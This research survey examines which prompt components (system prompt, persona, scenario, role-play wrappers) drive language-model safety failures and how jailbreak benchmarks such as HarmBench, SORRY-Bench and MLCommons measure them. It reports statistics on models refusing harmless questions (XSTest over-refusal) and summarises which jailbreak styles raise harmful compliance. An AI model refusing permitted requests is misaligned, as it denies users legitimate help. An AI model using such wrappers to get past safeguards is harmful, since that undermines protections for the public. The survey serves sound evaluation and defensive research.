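# Which Parts of a Prompt Drive Language-Model Safety Failures, and How to Benchmark Them

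## Safety tests and the parts of a prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Developers and outside researchers test whether some prompts lead a model to produce dangerous instructions, abuse, or other content its developers want it to withhold. They usually use a safety benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of prompts, a procedure for grading the answers, and a rule for combining the grades into a score.

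Prompts in everyday use usually contain more than a question. The company that runs the service may put its own instructions before the user's message, and the user may describe a situation or ask the model to play a character. Most benchmarks give the whole prompt one score, which doesn't show which part caused an unsafe answer. Anyone trying to fix the system needs that information.

### From a prompt to a rate

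Software for running these tests follows a common pattern. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, a test consists of a dataset of prompts, a "solver" that gets an answer to each, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. The solver can be as simple as a single call to the model. The scorer, or judge, may be a person, a list of phrases to search for, or a second language model given written criteria.

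Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the same path as a formula. A system L receives a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P; φ), where φ stands for the system's settings, such as the system prompt (the operator's instructions), the randomness of word choice and the maximum answer length. The judge J compares the response with the prompt and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for failure and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the average of these scores, so if the judge returns 1 for 14 of 200 prompts, the rate is 7%. The word "attack" is loose here, because the rate is calculated the same way for plain requests as for jailbreaks, which are prompts that aim to obtain an answer the model would normally refuse.

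This notation groups the system prompt with the settings, φ, although the model processes it as text along with the rest of the input. Two teams can therefore send the same benchmark prompts to the same model and still test different inputs if their system prompts differ.

The rate also depends on what the testers count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that many testers allow several attempts at each request and record a success if any attempt succeeds, so the result is a share of requests, not of answers. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99⁹⁰), even though the chance for any single answer is still 1%.

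### What the judge's label covers

When a request is harmful, the two outcomes that matter most are refusal, where the model declines the request, and harmful compliance, where it gives the harmful help the user asked for. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) uses a third label, "other", for answers that are neither.

That third group can be very large. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little presence in training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and sent them to three models. One judge counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which gave 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A second judge, a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, found 4 successes (2.7%). The researchers also read the final answers from one of the three models, Vicuna, and found that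 31 of 50 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

The opposite confusion occurs when a model declines and then helps anyway, because a judge that considers only the refusal would pass the answer. The *System Card* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which the model would not name an injection dose but then gave details of how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders flagged many such answers for their procedural detail, even where the model was discouraging drug use.

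Reducing even careful human labels to a binary score loses information. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares judges using human labels with three grades (failed, partially successful, successful). For two-way scoring, it merges the upper two, so a partially successful attack counts as much as a successful one. It also notes that a judge's false positives directly inflate the attack success rate.

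A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also run prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but are safe to answer, and count how often the model declines them, which are called false refusals. Anthropic reports both a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the harm, and an "over-refusal rate" on benign prompts. Testers need to measure the two rates separately because a change to the prompt can change either one without changing the other.

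### One request and its surroundings

A user might ask a model how to open a pin-tumbler lock, the ordinary kind on front doors and padlocks, without its key. The method is in locksmithing manuals, and a model can reasonably explain it. The question without any surrounding text is the *base request*.

Now suppose a hardware retailer offers the model as a shop assistant. The retailer's instructions, which come before anything the customer types, are the *system prompt*. For example, the retailer might instruct the model to discuss the shop's products and to suggest a professional for security problems. A customer adds a *persona* by asking the model to answer as a veteran locksmith, and a *scenario* by setting the question in an evening class for apprentices. If she mentions that she has locked herself out of her own shed, that is a *user fact*. If she asked about oil for a stiff lock ten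 minutes ago, that exchange is *earlier conversation*, which is sent to the model again with her new message. Her request for an answer in five numbered steps is an *output instruction*.

Each of these is a *prompt component*, a part of the input that a tester can identify and change separately. A *wrapper* is text placed around a base request, such as a persona and a scenario. Wrappers often end with *closing instructions*, a block containing the task, rules and output instructions.

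Researchers have not settled on one list of components. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) object that earlier robustness tests treated prompts as flat text. In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, they use five components: role, directive (the task itself), additional information, output formatting and examples. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), an analysis of prompts from real applications, lists seven, with constraints as a separate type. *Promptile* (2026), on reusing prompting strategies, distinguishes persona, scenario and information from earlier turns. The choice of list limits what a test can find. On the five-part list, the locked shed and the chat about oil would both count as additional information, and a tester who changed them together could not separate their effects.

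The model receives these components as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and continues it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, explains how a chat becomes such a sequence. The software joins the messages end to end and usually inserts special tokens that mark where each one begins and who is speaking. These markers can differ even between chat models built from the same base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones. The sequence often ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

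Prompts commonly have four roles (system, user, assistant and tool), with the tool role holding results from other software. One role can contain several components. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), a notation for recording what agentic systems read, lists instructions, persona, tool descriptions and behavioural constraints all under the system role. The same component can also appear in different roles, so the veteran locksmith could be in the retailer's text or the customer's.

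The slot a text occupies can greatly affect how a model responds to it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong statement in a model's own reasoning on arithmetic and logic problems and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the statement, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool result, or an entry in a system memory block. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these labels significantly raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repetition alone might explain some of that, since the baseline contained the statement only once, but the labels also differed from one another. With Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, the repeated statement raised the correction rate by 3.3 points as a tool result and by 86.7 points as a memory entry. These were not safety tests,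 and each setting had only 30 problems. Still, a benchmark that stores a prompt's words without the speaker markers omits information that can change the model's answer.

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose that a team tests a set of harmful requests in four forms and counts harmful compliance. The rates here are invented:

- plain request: 2%
- persona added: 5%
- scenario added: 6%
- persona and scenario both added: 40%

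The persona alone raises the failure rate by 3 percentage points, and the scenario alone raises it by 4. If these effects simply added, the rate with both would be 2 + 3 + 4 = 9%, but the observed rate is 40%. The other 31 points are the *interaction*, the amount by which one component's effect changes when the other is present.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the interaction contrast, for two causes of a disease. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives it as the risk with both factors, minus the risk with only the first, minus the risk with only the second, plus the risk with neither. Here that is 40 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 31.

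A *main effect* is the average change that a component produces across the settings of the other components. The persona adds 3 points without the scenario and 34 with it (from 6% to 40%), so its main effect is 18.5 points. The scenario adds 4 points without the persona and 35 with it, so its main effect is 19.5 points. Neither average is close to any change observed in the test. MathWorld's *Main Effect* warns that a main effect can hide an interaction, and that the separate comparisons are more informative when the interaction is strong.

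The size of an interaction depends on the scale, and whether there is one at all can too, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. In ratios, the persona multiplies the failure rate by 2.5 and the scenario multiplies it by 3, so the predicted rate for the pair is 2% × 2.5 × 3 = 15%. If the team had observed 15%, there would be no interaction in ratios but one of 6 points in percentages. At the observed 40%, there is an interaction on both scales. Percentage points are practical because they convert easily into numbers of answers: in 1,000 prompts with both components, the team would see 310 more failures than if the two effects simply added.

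None of this is visible to a benchmark that contains only the complete prompt. It would report 40%, and very different situations can produce that figure. The rates in this table are again invented:

| Situation | Plain request | Persona added | Scenario added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two components work together | 2% | 5% | 6% | 40% |
| The persona accounts for almost everything | 2% | 39% | 3% | 40% |
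| The model already fails on the plain request | 38% | 39% | 39% | 40% |

Better handling of personas would prevent most failures in the second row but hardly any in the third, where the model gives harmful help to people who ask for it directly.

Testing one component at a time does not reliably show how much each contributes either. In the first row, a team that adds each component separately to the plain request will find small effects of 3 and 4 points and may stop there. A team that starts from the complete prompt will find that removing the persona lowers the rate by 34 points and removing the scenario lowers it by 35. Those drops add up to 69 points, although the whole wrapper raised the rate by only 38. Both teams have measured correctly, but they cannot divide the increase into two separate shares because most of it needs both components. Something similar happens in real models.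 Chowdhury and colleagues found that a component with a small effect alone can become influential once others are present.

### Three questions about one failure

"Which part was responsible?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can point to three different places in the same prompt.

In one sense, a part of a prompt drives a safety failure if it causes the outcome to change. To find that part, a tester adds, removes or replaces one component and holds the rest fixed. In the roleplay prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the harmful request stayed unchanged and in plain view, but the wrapper around it turned refusals into harmful answers, even though the wrapper itself contained no dangerous information.

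The second meaning concerns which part of the prompt carries the harm, and here it was the request. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested this by writing a benign counterpart to each harmful request, on the same topic and in the same form, and putting it in the same wrapper. A roleplay wrapper around a benign request is harmless. Other parts of a prompt can also carry the harm. In the lock example the base request is mild, but if the customer replaces her own shed with the house of a neighbour who is away, and adds that nobody must notice, the change in user facts turns an ordinary question into a request for help with a burglary. The judge should then label the same five steps differently. A tester who varies user facts has to watch for this, because a component can change what counts as a failure as well as how often the model fails.

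The third question is which part a developer could fix. The retailer cannot rewrite what customers ask, or retrain a model that another company supplies, but it can write the system prompt. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, once through its programming interface without a system prompt and once in its consumer product with a near-final version of that product's system prompt. The harmless response rate was 94.67% without the system prompt and 99.53% with it, while refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic encourages developers who build on the interface to add their own safeguards in the system prompt. The comparison tests a long system prompt as a whole, so it does not show which sentences helped. It does show that changing one part of a prompt can reduce failures triggered by another, since the harmful requests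 were the same in both tests and the improvement came from the system prompt.

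## How safety benchmarks record prompts

A tester can compare a prompt with and without one of its parts only if it is clear where that part begins and ends. Some benchmarks store each prompt as a single piece of text, and others keep the request apart from whatever surrounds it. The lock question from the hardware shop illustrates the four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the file would contain |
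|---|---|
| Flat list | The question, as one line among many unrelated ones |
| Contrast set | The question, and a near-copy about getting into a neighbour's house |
| Base requests crossed with rewritings | The question once, then the same question as a role-play, in slang, in French and so on |
| Full component record | Separate entries for the retailer's system prompt, the persona, the scenario, the user fact, the question and the output instruction |

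### Flat lists of requests

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. AdvBench contains only the user's part of a prompt, so whoever runs the test supplies the system prompt and the speaker markers.

A list like this can show how often a model gives harmful help with plain requests, and whether one model does so more often than another. It is much less useful for explaining why, because topic, wording and length all change from one row to the next. Every AdvBench request is also an imperative, as Xie, Qi and colleagues point out in *SORRY-Bench* (2024), so the set cannot show whether models treat questions differently. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examines the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and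 a later set, HarmBench, and finds an unusual number of openly incriminating expressions, which it argues real wrongdoers rarely use. When a model refuses a request containing one, the list alone cannot show whether the expression or the underlying harm caused the refusal.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make attack methods comparable, after finding that earlier papers used at least nine different evaluation setups. It contains 510 harmful "behaviours", meaning things a public model should not do. Of these, 200 are self-contained requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 110 come with an image, and 100 are "contextual", meaning that a passage of background accompanies the request. HarmBench stores the passage and the request as separate strings. The list contains no attacks. Separate methods turn each behaviour into test prompts, and the researchers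 compared 18 such methods on 33 models and defences.

HarmBench's separate context strings don't work as an experiment on the effect of context. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) states that realistic narrative or personal contexts substantially increase jailbreak success. Comparing HarmBench's categories cannot confirm this, because the contextual and self-contained requests are different. A tester also cannot simply delete the context. For example, one behaviour asks for a misleading political email to a voter described in the context, and the request makes no sense without that description. Mazeika and colleagues included contexts to obtain requests that a search engine could not easily satisfy.

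Researchers still use both lists, often as raw material for larger collections. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) examined whether harmful content appears in a model's reasoning before it answers. The study pooled HarmBench with six other sources, ran about 41,000 prompts on each of 15 models, and used AdvBench in a separate set to check the results on unfamiliar data. To combine the sources, the researchers mapped each one's fields to a single column of prompt text plus a source label, then removed near-duplicates. Both steps suit a study of reasoning, but a single column does not record the boundary between context and request, and removing near-duplicates tends to discard the closely matched prompts needed to compare components.

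### Safe and unsafe contrast sets

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for false refusals with 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types, that share vocabulary with unsafe requests. Some use a figure of speech or a word with two meanings, and others ask for a definition or mention a historical event. The benchmark also has 200 unsafe questions, each a minimal edit of a safe one. For example, a question about how to "kill a Python process" is paired with one about killing a person. There are fewer unsafe questions because, in the types on discrimination and privacy, one unsafe question is the contrast for two safe ones.

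Because the two questions in a pair share most of their words, a model that refuses both is probably reacting to the vocabulary. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 96% of the safe questions that placed violent or criminal words in an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game, but only 12% of those asking for public information about public figures and institutions. Röttger and colleagues attribute this pattern to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. If the test had included only harmful requests, this sensitivity would have made the model look safer.

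A contrast set like XSTest provides little evidence about wrappers because every prompt is a single sentence, with no persona, scenario or closing instruction to remove. The edits also change different things in different pairs (the target of an action in one, its setting in another), so the overall refusal rate does not isolate the effect of a single component. XSTest tested some models with and without a system prompt, but that text was added at test time and is not a field in the dataset.

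XSTest remains in use. Inspect Evals' *XSTest* packages it as a test for the UK AI Security Institute's software and keeps the safe and unsafe prompts separate. QCRI's *XS Test*, part of an evaluation platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, combines them into one score, the share of all prompts that the model handles correctly. On XSTest's full 450 prompts, a model would score 56% by answering everything and 44% by refusing everything. A middling score therefore does not show whether a model refuses too much or too little, which the contrast between safe and unsafe prompts was designed to measure.

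### Base requests crossed with rewritings

Another way to isolate a change is to keep the request and alter its presentation. For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues assembled 440 base requests, ten on each of 44 topics, and phrased them all as imperatives. They then rewrote each one in 20 ways, producing 8,800 more prompts. The rewrites use six writing styles (including questions, slang and role-play), five persuasion techniques, four encodings and translations into five languages. Because every version covers the same 440 requests, subtracting a model's compliance rate on the base requests from its rate on one type of rewrite estimates the average effect of that type.

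The effects differed greatly between models. Role-play lowered the share of requests fulfilled by 4 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and raised it by 30 points for Mistral-7B, with the other six models in between. Encodings usually lowered this share, but mainly because the models could not decode the text and produced nonsense. The judge counted the nonsense with the refusals, so a lower share here does not mean that a model has become safer.

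Because SORRY-Bench applies one rewriting at a time, it can show that technical vocabulary raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 points across the eight models, but not whether technical vocabulary matters more inside a role-play. The grid also leaves out some parts of the input, such as the special markers that format a chat. When Xie and colleagues removed these markers, fulfilment of unsafe requests rose by 7 to 30 points for Llama 2 and Gemma, while Llama 3 models remained robust. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a later paper on psychologically informed refusals, keeps the crossed structure and uses 19 of the 20 rewritings, omitting only the question form.

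*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) separates the attack from the request more formally. It represents each jailbreak as a small program, a sequence of text transformations that accepts any request as input. The benchmark applies 83 programs to 50 AdvBench requests. One program leaves the request unchanged as a baseline, 22 reproduce known jailbreaks, and an automated search produced the other 60, ten for each of six models.

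Because the steps are explicit, a tester could in principle remove one and run the rest. Doumbouya and colleagues instead grouped 10,460 programs by their number of steps and found that programs with more steps generally succeeded more often. This is weak evidence about any particular step, because longer programs also contain different steps from shorter ones, the search built new programs from earlier successes, and it scored each program on only five requests. When a single step holds an entire role-play text, the program also does not separate the persona from the scenario.

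### The MLCommons grid

The crossed design has since reached industry benchmarks. In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, published a benchmark with two separate dimensions, hazard and attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a *hazard* as a category of harm, such as violent crime or defamation, and an *attack* as the mechanism someone uses to induce it. Any attack can in principle be combined with any hazard.

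The benchmark has 264 base requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The team ran about 12,000 existing test prompts on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely, preferring prompts that most models had handled safely. Two reviewers then chose short, clear requests that would be easy to transform. The base requests are therefore not a random sample of harmful requests, because they were selected to leave room for an attack to change the models' responses.

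The attacks come from published research, practitioners and community submissions. MLCommons implemented 12, including at least one from each of the eight categories in its taxonomy. For each attack, it chose the settings that had worked best on three development models. It reports results for only 11 because its judge could not handle the attack in the category "Content Framing & Deception". MLCommons keeps the attack texts private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to the test.

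Eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, completed the evaluation. Three are "Accessible" models with at most 31 billion parameters, and five are larger. Each model received every base request in its plain form and in transformed versions, with each version sent as a separate single message. The judge counted an answer as unsafe if it gave actionable help with the hazard or, for most hazards, if it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable. This definition is broader than harmful compliance because it includes answers that endorse violence without giving practical help.

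The main measure is the *Resilience Gap*:

Resilience Gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that the judge considers safe. The gap is the NVR on plain requests minus the NVR under attack, so a positive gap means that attacks made the system less safe. Across all systems, the NVR fell from 88.92% on plain requests to 81.35% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the corresponding unsafe rates, 11.08% and 18.65%, as precise, because their judge makes many errors.

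The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, so the overall rise comes almost entirely from the smaller ones. The sample is too small to establish size as the cause. One of the smaller systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one attack, which may have inflated its gap.

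Progress since the earlier release is also hard to measure, because the new version uses different systems, requests, attacks and judges. In 2025 MLCommons tested 39 models with version 0.5 of the benchmark, which introduced the Resilience Gap, and none did as well under attack as on ordinary safety prompts. The average gap for text systems was 19.8 points in that version and 7.57 in the new one, but this fall does not show that models have become safer.

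### Results by hazard and by attack

Attacks affected some hazards much more than others:

| Hazard | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Unsafe on plain requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 16.67 | 1.56 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 17.85 | 3.65 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 20.45 | 8.85 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 16.87 | 7.29 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 14.78 | 5.21 |
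| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 22.66 | 14.06 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 19.74 | 11.46 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 21.79 | 17.71 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 20.60 | 17.71 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 16.05 | 14.06 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 17.67 | 20.31 |

The rates span almost 19 points on plain requests but only eight under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that systems refuse most reliably. However, the rates on plain requests are based on few answers. Each hazard has 192 of them, from 24 requests to each of eight systems, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

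Among attack categories, "Role-Play and Templates" had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 35.7%, followed by "Wrappers and Schemas", at 32.8%. MLCommons uses the second name for attacks that place the request in a structured container, a narrower meaning of "wrapper" than any text around a request. Encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and two kinds of small textual change all fell between 12.0% and 14.9%, only about one to four points above the overall rate for plain requests. Giving the request a legitimising frame or a required output structure seems to work better than disguising its text. The low rates for encodings may be partly because, as in SORRY-Bench, a system that cannot decode a prompt will often answer harmlessly.

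Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests. They may be genuinely robust, but Maple and colleagues offer other explanations. The systems may have failed to interpret some transformed prompts, or the judge may have failed to interpret some disguised answers. The systems may also have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused for that reason, whatever the request inside.

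The benchmark's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities because all 264 base requests are hazardous. A system that refuses on form alone would also refuse a harmless request in the same wrapper. Adding harmless counterparts, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with their roleplay wrappers, would help. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

### Why an attack is still one unit

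The grid separates the request from the attack but does not divide the attack into its parts. A role-play attack may contain a persona, a scenario, rules for the character and an output instruction. MLCommons applies these together and records one result. The 35.7% shows that role-play attacks work on these systems, but not which part makes them work. The invented 40% for a persona and scenario together has the same limitation.

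Comparing the categories also doesn't fully separate the effect of role-play from that of output instructions. MLCommons assigns each attack to one category, based on its dominant mechanism, so the counts don't overlap. An attack that is mainly role-play but also demands a fixed output format would count only as role-play, so the 35.7% for role-play may include some of the effect of output instructions.

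To find out which part matters, a tester would need versions of the same attack with different combinations of parts removed. Four parts that can each be present or absent give 2⁴ = 16 versions, including the plain request. Testing a single attack on all 264 base requests would therefore take 4,224 prompts.

MLCommons reports results for each hazard averaged over attacks, and for each attack averaged over hazards. The published results therefore don't show whether an attack works better for some hazards than others, such as whether role-play is especially effective for defamation. The benchmark's design could measure this.

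### Prompts with every component recorded

In a full component record, a tester can change one entry and leave the others alone. *SameFact* (2026) applies this to situations in which a model must respond to a proposed action. It contains 300 pairs of safe and unsafe versions. The two versions in a pair differ in exactly one safety fact and share the task text, the earlier observations, the proposed action and all other facts. The pairs cover four kinds of fact in three action contexts, with 25 pairs for each combination. If a model's responses to the two versions differ consistently, the changed fact is responsible. But since only one fact changes at a time, the pairs cannot show how two facts interact.

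A benchmark can also leave out parts of a prompt that are hard to vary independently. *Green Shielding* (2026) studies variation in how users phrase requests and varies content, format and tone separately. It deliberately excludes factors that depend on other parts of the prompt, such as how confidently a user states a misleading belief, which can vary only when the prompt contains such a belief. This makes the remaining effects easier to interpret, but it omits some features that real users often combine.

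A third approach adds labels to existing prompts. Zheng and colleagues took four datasets, covering biomedical questions, translation, programming problems and code generation. They added components that the original prompts lacked, then labelled each sentence with the components it belongs to. Their experiments measure whether changing a component worsens the model's performance, not which components lead to harmful answers.

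### Do safety benchmarks overlook prompt structure?

By 2025, several safety benchmarks already recorded some of the structure of prompts. HarmBench stored contexts separately, XSTest matched safe questions with unsafe ones, and both SORRY-Bench and h4rm3l kept the request apart from its rewriting. Zheng and colleagues were therefore too broad when they wrote that year that safety benchmarks "generally overlook the compositional structure of prompts", though the criticism is fair for AdvBench, one of their examples. MLCommons has since added a standard safety baseline and a taxonomy of attacks to the crossed design.

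The criticism applies much more strongly to the parts inside a wrapper. Neither SORRY-Bench nor MLCommons varies the persona, scenario and closing instructions of a role-play separately. The programs in h4rm3l could be used for some of this, but its published comparison counts steps instead of removing them one by one. *SameFact* isolates a single component, but it is a fact about the situation, not part of a jailbreak.

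Reusing a benchmark can also discard structure. The single prompt column in *Chain of Risk* and QCRI's combined XSTest score both leave out distinctions that the original researchers recorded. A researcher studying prompt components would have to return to the original files, and would still have to divide the wrappers of role-play attacks into parts.

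## Labelling a prompt's parts and tracing a failure to one

Dividing existing prompts into parts by hand is slow, so Zheng and colleagues automated it with PromptAnatomy, which uses their list of five components. They used a second method, ComPerturb, to alter one labelled part at a time and measure how often five models then failed at ordinary tasks.

### How PromptAnatomy labels a prompt

A language model can label a whole prompt in one pass, but it makes mistakes on long ones. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a prompt about password strength, its labelled version left out two sentences from the middle. One stated the calculation to perform and the other contained the password. PromptAnatomy therefore works sentence by sentence:

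1. It splits the prompt at full stops and question marks.
2. It collects up to two sentences before and two after each sentence as context. Without them, an instruction like "Use the following format" is hard to classify.
3. A language model reads the sentence in this context and assigns it one or more of five labels: role, directive, additional information, output formatting and examples.
4. The software looks for sentences that still have no label and classifies them again.

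To test the labels, four people annotated prompts by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion, with a fifth person deciding when they couldn't agree. A prompt counted as correct only if every sentence in it had exactly the right labels. GPT-4o scored 100% on all four datasets. Five other models averaged between 88% and about 93%, and the lowest single result was 82.5%, for Gemma3-12B on code-generation prompts.

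The boundaries between components can be unclear even when the labelling gets a perfect score. Zheng and colleagues print two versions of the reference labels for the password prompt. The sentence asking for the minimum number of operations is part of the directive in one version and additional information in the other. Their example prompts also use separate sentences for each component. A customer in the lock example might instead write, "As a veteran locksmith, tell my apprentices in five steps how to open this lock." This sentence combines a persona, a scenario, a request and an output instruction. PromptAnatomy could give it several labels, but a tester would have to rewrite the sentence to remove only one part.

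### What ComPerturb measured

ComPerturb changes each component in five ways. It inserts special characters at 10% of token positions, replaces 10% of the words with synonyms, deletes 10% of the words, rewrites one sentence, or deletes the whole component. With 1,000 prompts in each of four datasets, this produced 100,000 altered prompts. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3.3-70B and Gemma3-12B.

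The paper's attack success rates measure how often the model failed its task, not how often it produced harmful output. On biomedical questions and password problems, an attack succeeded if the answer no longer contained the correct result. A translation failed if it scored below 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. For code generation, GPT-4o judged whether the program was correct. A refusal to answer a harmless biomedical question would therefore count as a successful attack.

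Zheng and colleagues give these average failure rates across all models and datasets:

| Component altered | Four smaller changes (range) | Whole component deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 59.7–61.3% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 54.8–56.0% | 61.8% |
| Output formatting | 52.8–54.0% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 52.7–54.4% | 54.8% |
| Role | 51.8–53.0% | 53.4% |
| Control group | 54.2–54.7% | 61.4% |

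The directive was clearly the most fragile part. When it was deleted, all five models failed at least 99% of the time, but that result was nearly inevitable because, in the published examples, the directive includes the material the model has to work on, such as the Latin passage to translate.

The other rows are harder to interpret. In these averages, the control group, which is supposed to leave every meaningful component alone, has higher failure rates than role, output formatting and examples for every type of change, although the paper states that it had the lowest. The rates for additional information exceed the control group's by at most about one percentage point. The paper also gives no failure rate for unaltered prompts, so many of these failures might have happened anyway. For the directive, special characters (60.4%) did slightly more damage than synonyms (59.7%) or rewriting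 (59.9%), contrary to the paper's claim that changes of meaning do more damage than typographical noise.

Zheng and colleagues also report results after filtering by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. They divided each altered prompt's perplexity by that of the original and kept the 20% with the highest ratios. A higher ratio means the text has become less predictable, so this filter favours the most disturbed prompts, although they describe it as a way to keep prompts plausible. The retained prompts caused more failures than average, as would be expected of the most disturbed prompts, but the researchers take this as support for the filter.

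The filter raised the average for deleting the directive from 84.7% to 87.9%, and the average for inserting special characters into the role from 52.2% to 59.3%. The filter also seems to affect the paper's main comparison with two earlier testing tools. GPT-4o's best result on biomedical questions in that comparison is 64.98%, which equals the average of its five filtered directive results, including deletion. The earlier tools reached 42.50% and 44.37%.

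The version that appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026 has the same figures as the 2025 preprint and adds definitions of the components, details of the annotation and a check of the filter.

These experiments show which parts of a prompt a model needs to complete a task. Safety failures could easily follow the opposite pattern, because deleting the directive from a harmful prompt usually removes the harmful request, which should reduce harmful compliance.

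### Deleting, replacing and swapping a part

To trace a single unsafe answer, a tester changes a suspected part and checks whether the failure persists. There are three common ways to make the change, shown here for the locksmith persona:

| Change | Example | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the persona | Whether the failure needs this text | The prompt also becomes shorter and may stop making sense |
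| Neutral replacement | Use "a helpful assistant" instead | Whether the failure needs this content, or only some text in this position | No text is completely neutral |
| Matched alternative | Use "a veteran accountant" instead | Whether the failure needs this particular detail | The alternative may differ in several ways at once |

Deleting words from a prompt often identifies more than one possible cause of a failure. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), researchers ran each prompt 100 times and masked words until no more than five outputs were toxic. An unfinished sentence about a suspended teacher led the model OLMo to produce toxic text in 24 of 100 runs. Masking "forcing" reduced this to 1, masking "for" reduced it to 0, and masking the final "a" reduced it to 4. All three words count as explanations under this method, although few people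 would consider "a" the cause. Removing any word from a fragment this short can change how the sentence is likely to continue.

Repeated runs are necessary because a model's output is usually partly random. At a failure rate of 24%, an unchanged prompt gives a safe answer about three times in four, so one safe answer after an edit is very weak evidence that the edit helped. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) gives a formal account in which an altered prompt explains the original sampled answer only if it makes a substantially different answer likely enough.

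Matched alternatives are common in work on text classification. A typical algorithm replaces keywords in a film review, such as "terrible" with "great", until the model classifies the review differently. A tester can also ask a model which change would have altered its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds such explanations unreliable and stresses that testers should check them in a new conversation, where the model's earlier decision cannot influence the result.

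### Dividing a failure with Shapley values

If several parts contributed, a tester may want to give each one a share of the increase in the failure rate. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, provide a standard way to do this. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) applies them to adjectives in prompts. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the prompt contains the set of components S. With M components in total, the Shapley value of component i is:

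φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The formula is equivalent to adding the components one by one in every possible order and averaging the change when i is added.

The earlier invented rates were 2% for a plain request, 5% with a persona, 6% with a scenario and 40% with both. The two components can be added in only two orders, so each one's Shapley value is the average of its effect alone and its effect when the other is present. This average, which is also the component's main effect, is 18.5 points for the persona and 19.5 for the scenario. The two values add up to 38 points, the full increase over the plain request.

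The total doesn't show that 31 of the 38 points appear only when both parts are present. The Shapley calculation splits those 31 points equally, 15.5 to each part. Now suppose the persona alone had produced a failure rate of 20.5% and the scenario alone 21.5%, with the other two rates unchanged. The Shapley values would still be 18.5 and 19.5, but the effects would add with no interaction. Making the model robust to personas would cut the combined prompt's failure rate by 34 points in the first case, but only 18.5 in the second.

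With three components, Shapley values and main effects weight the comparisons differently. A main effect weights the four possible settings of the other two components equally. A Shapley value gives a weight of one third each to the setting with neither component and the setting with both, and one sixth to each of the two settings with only one.

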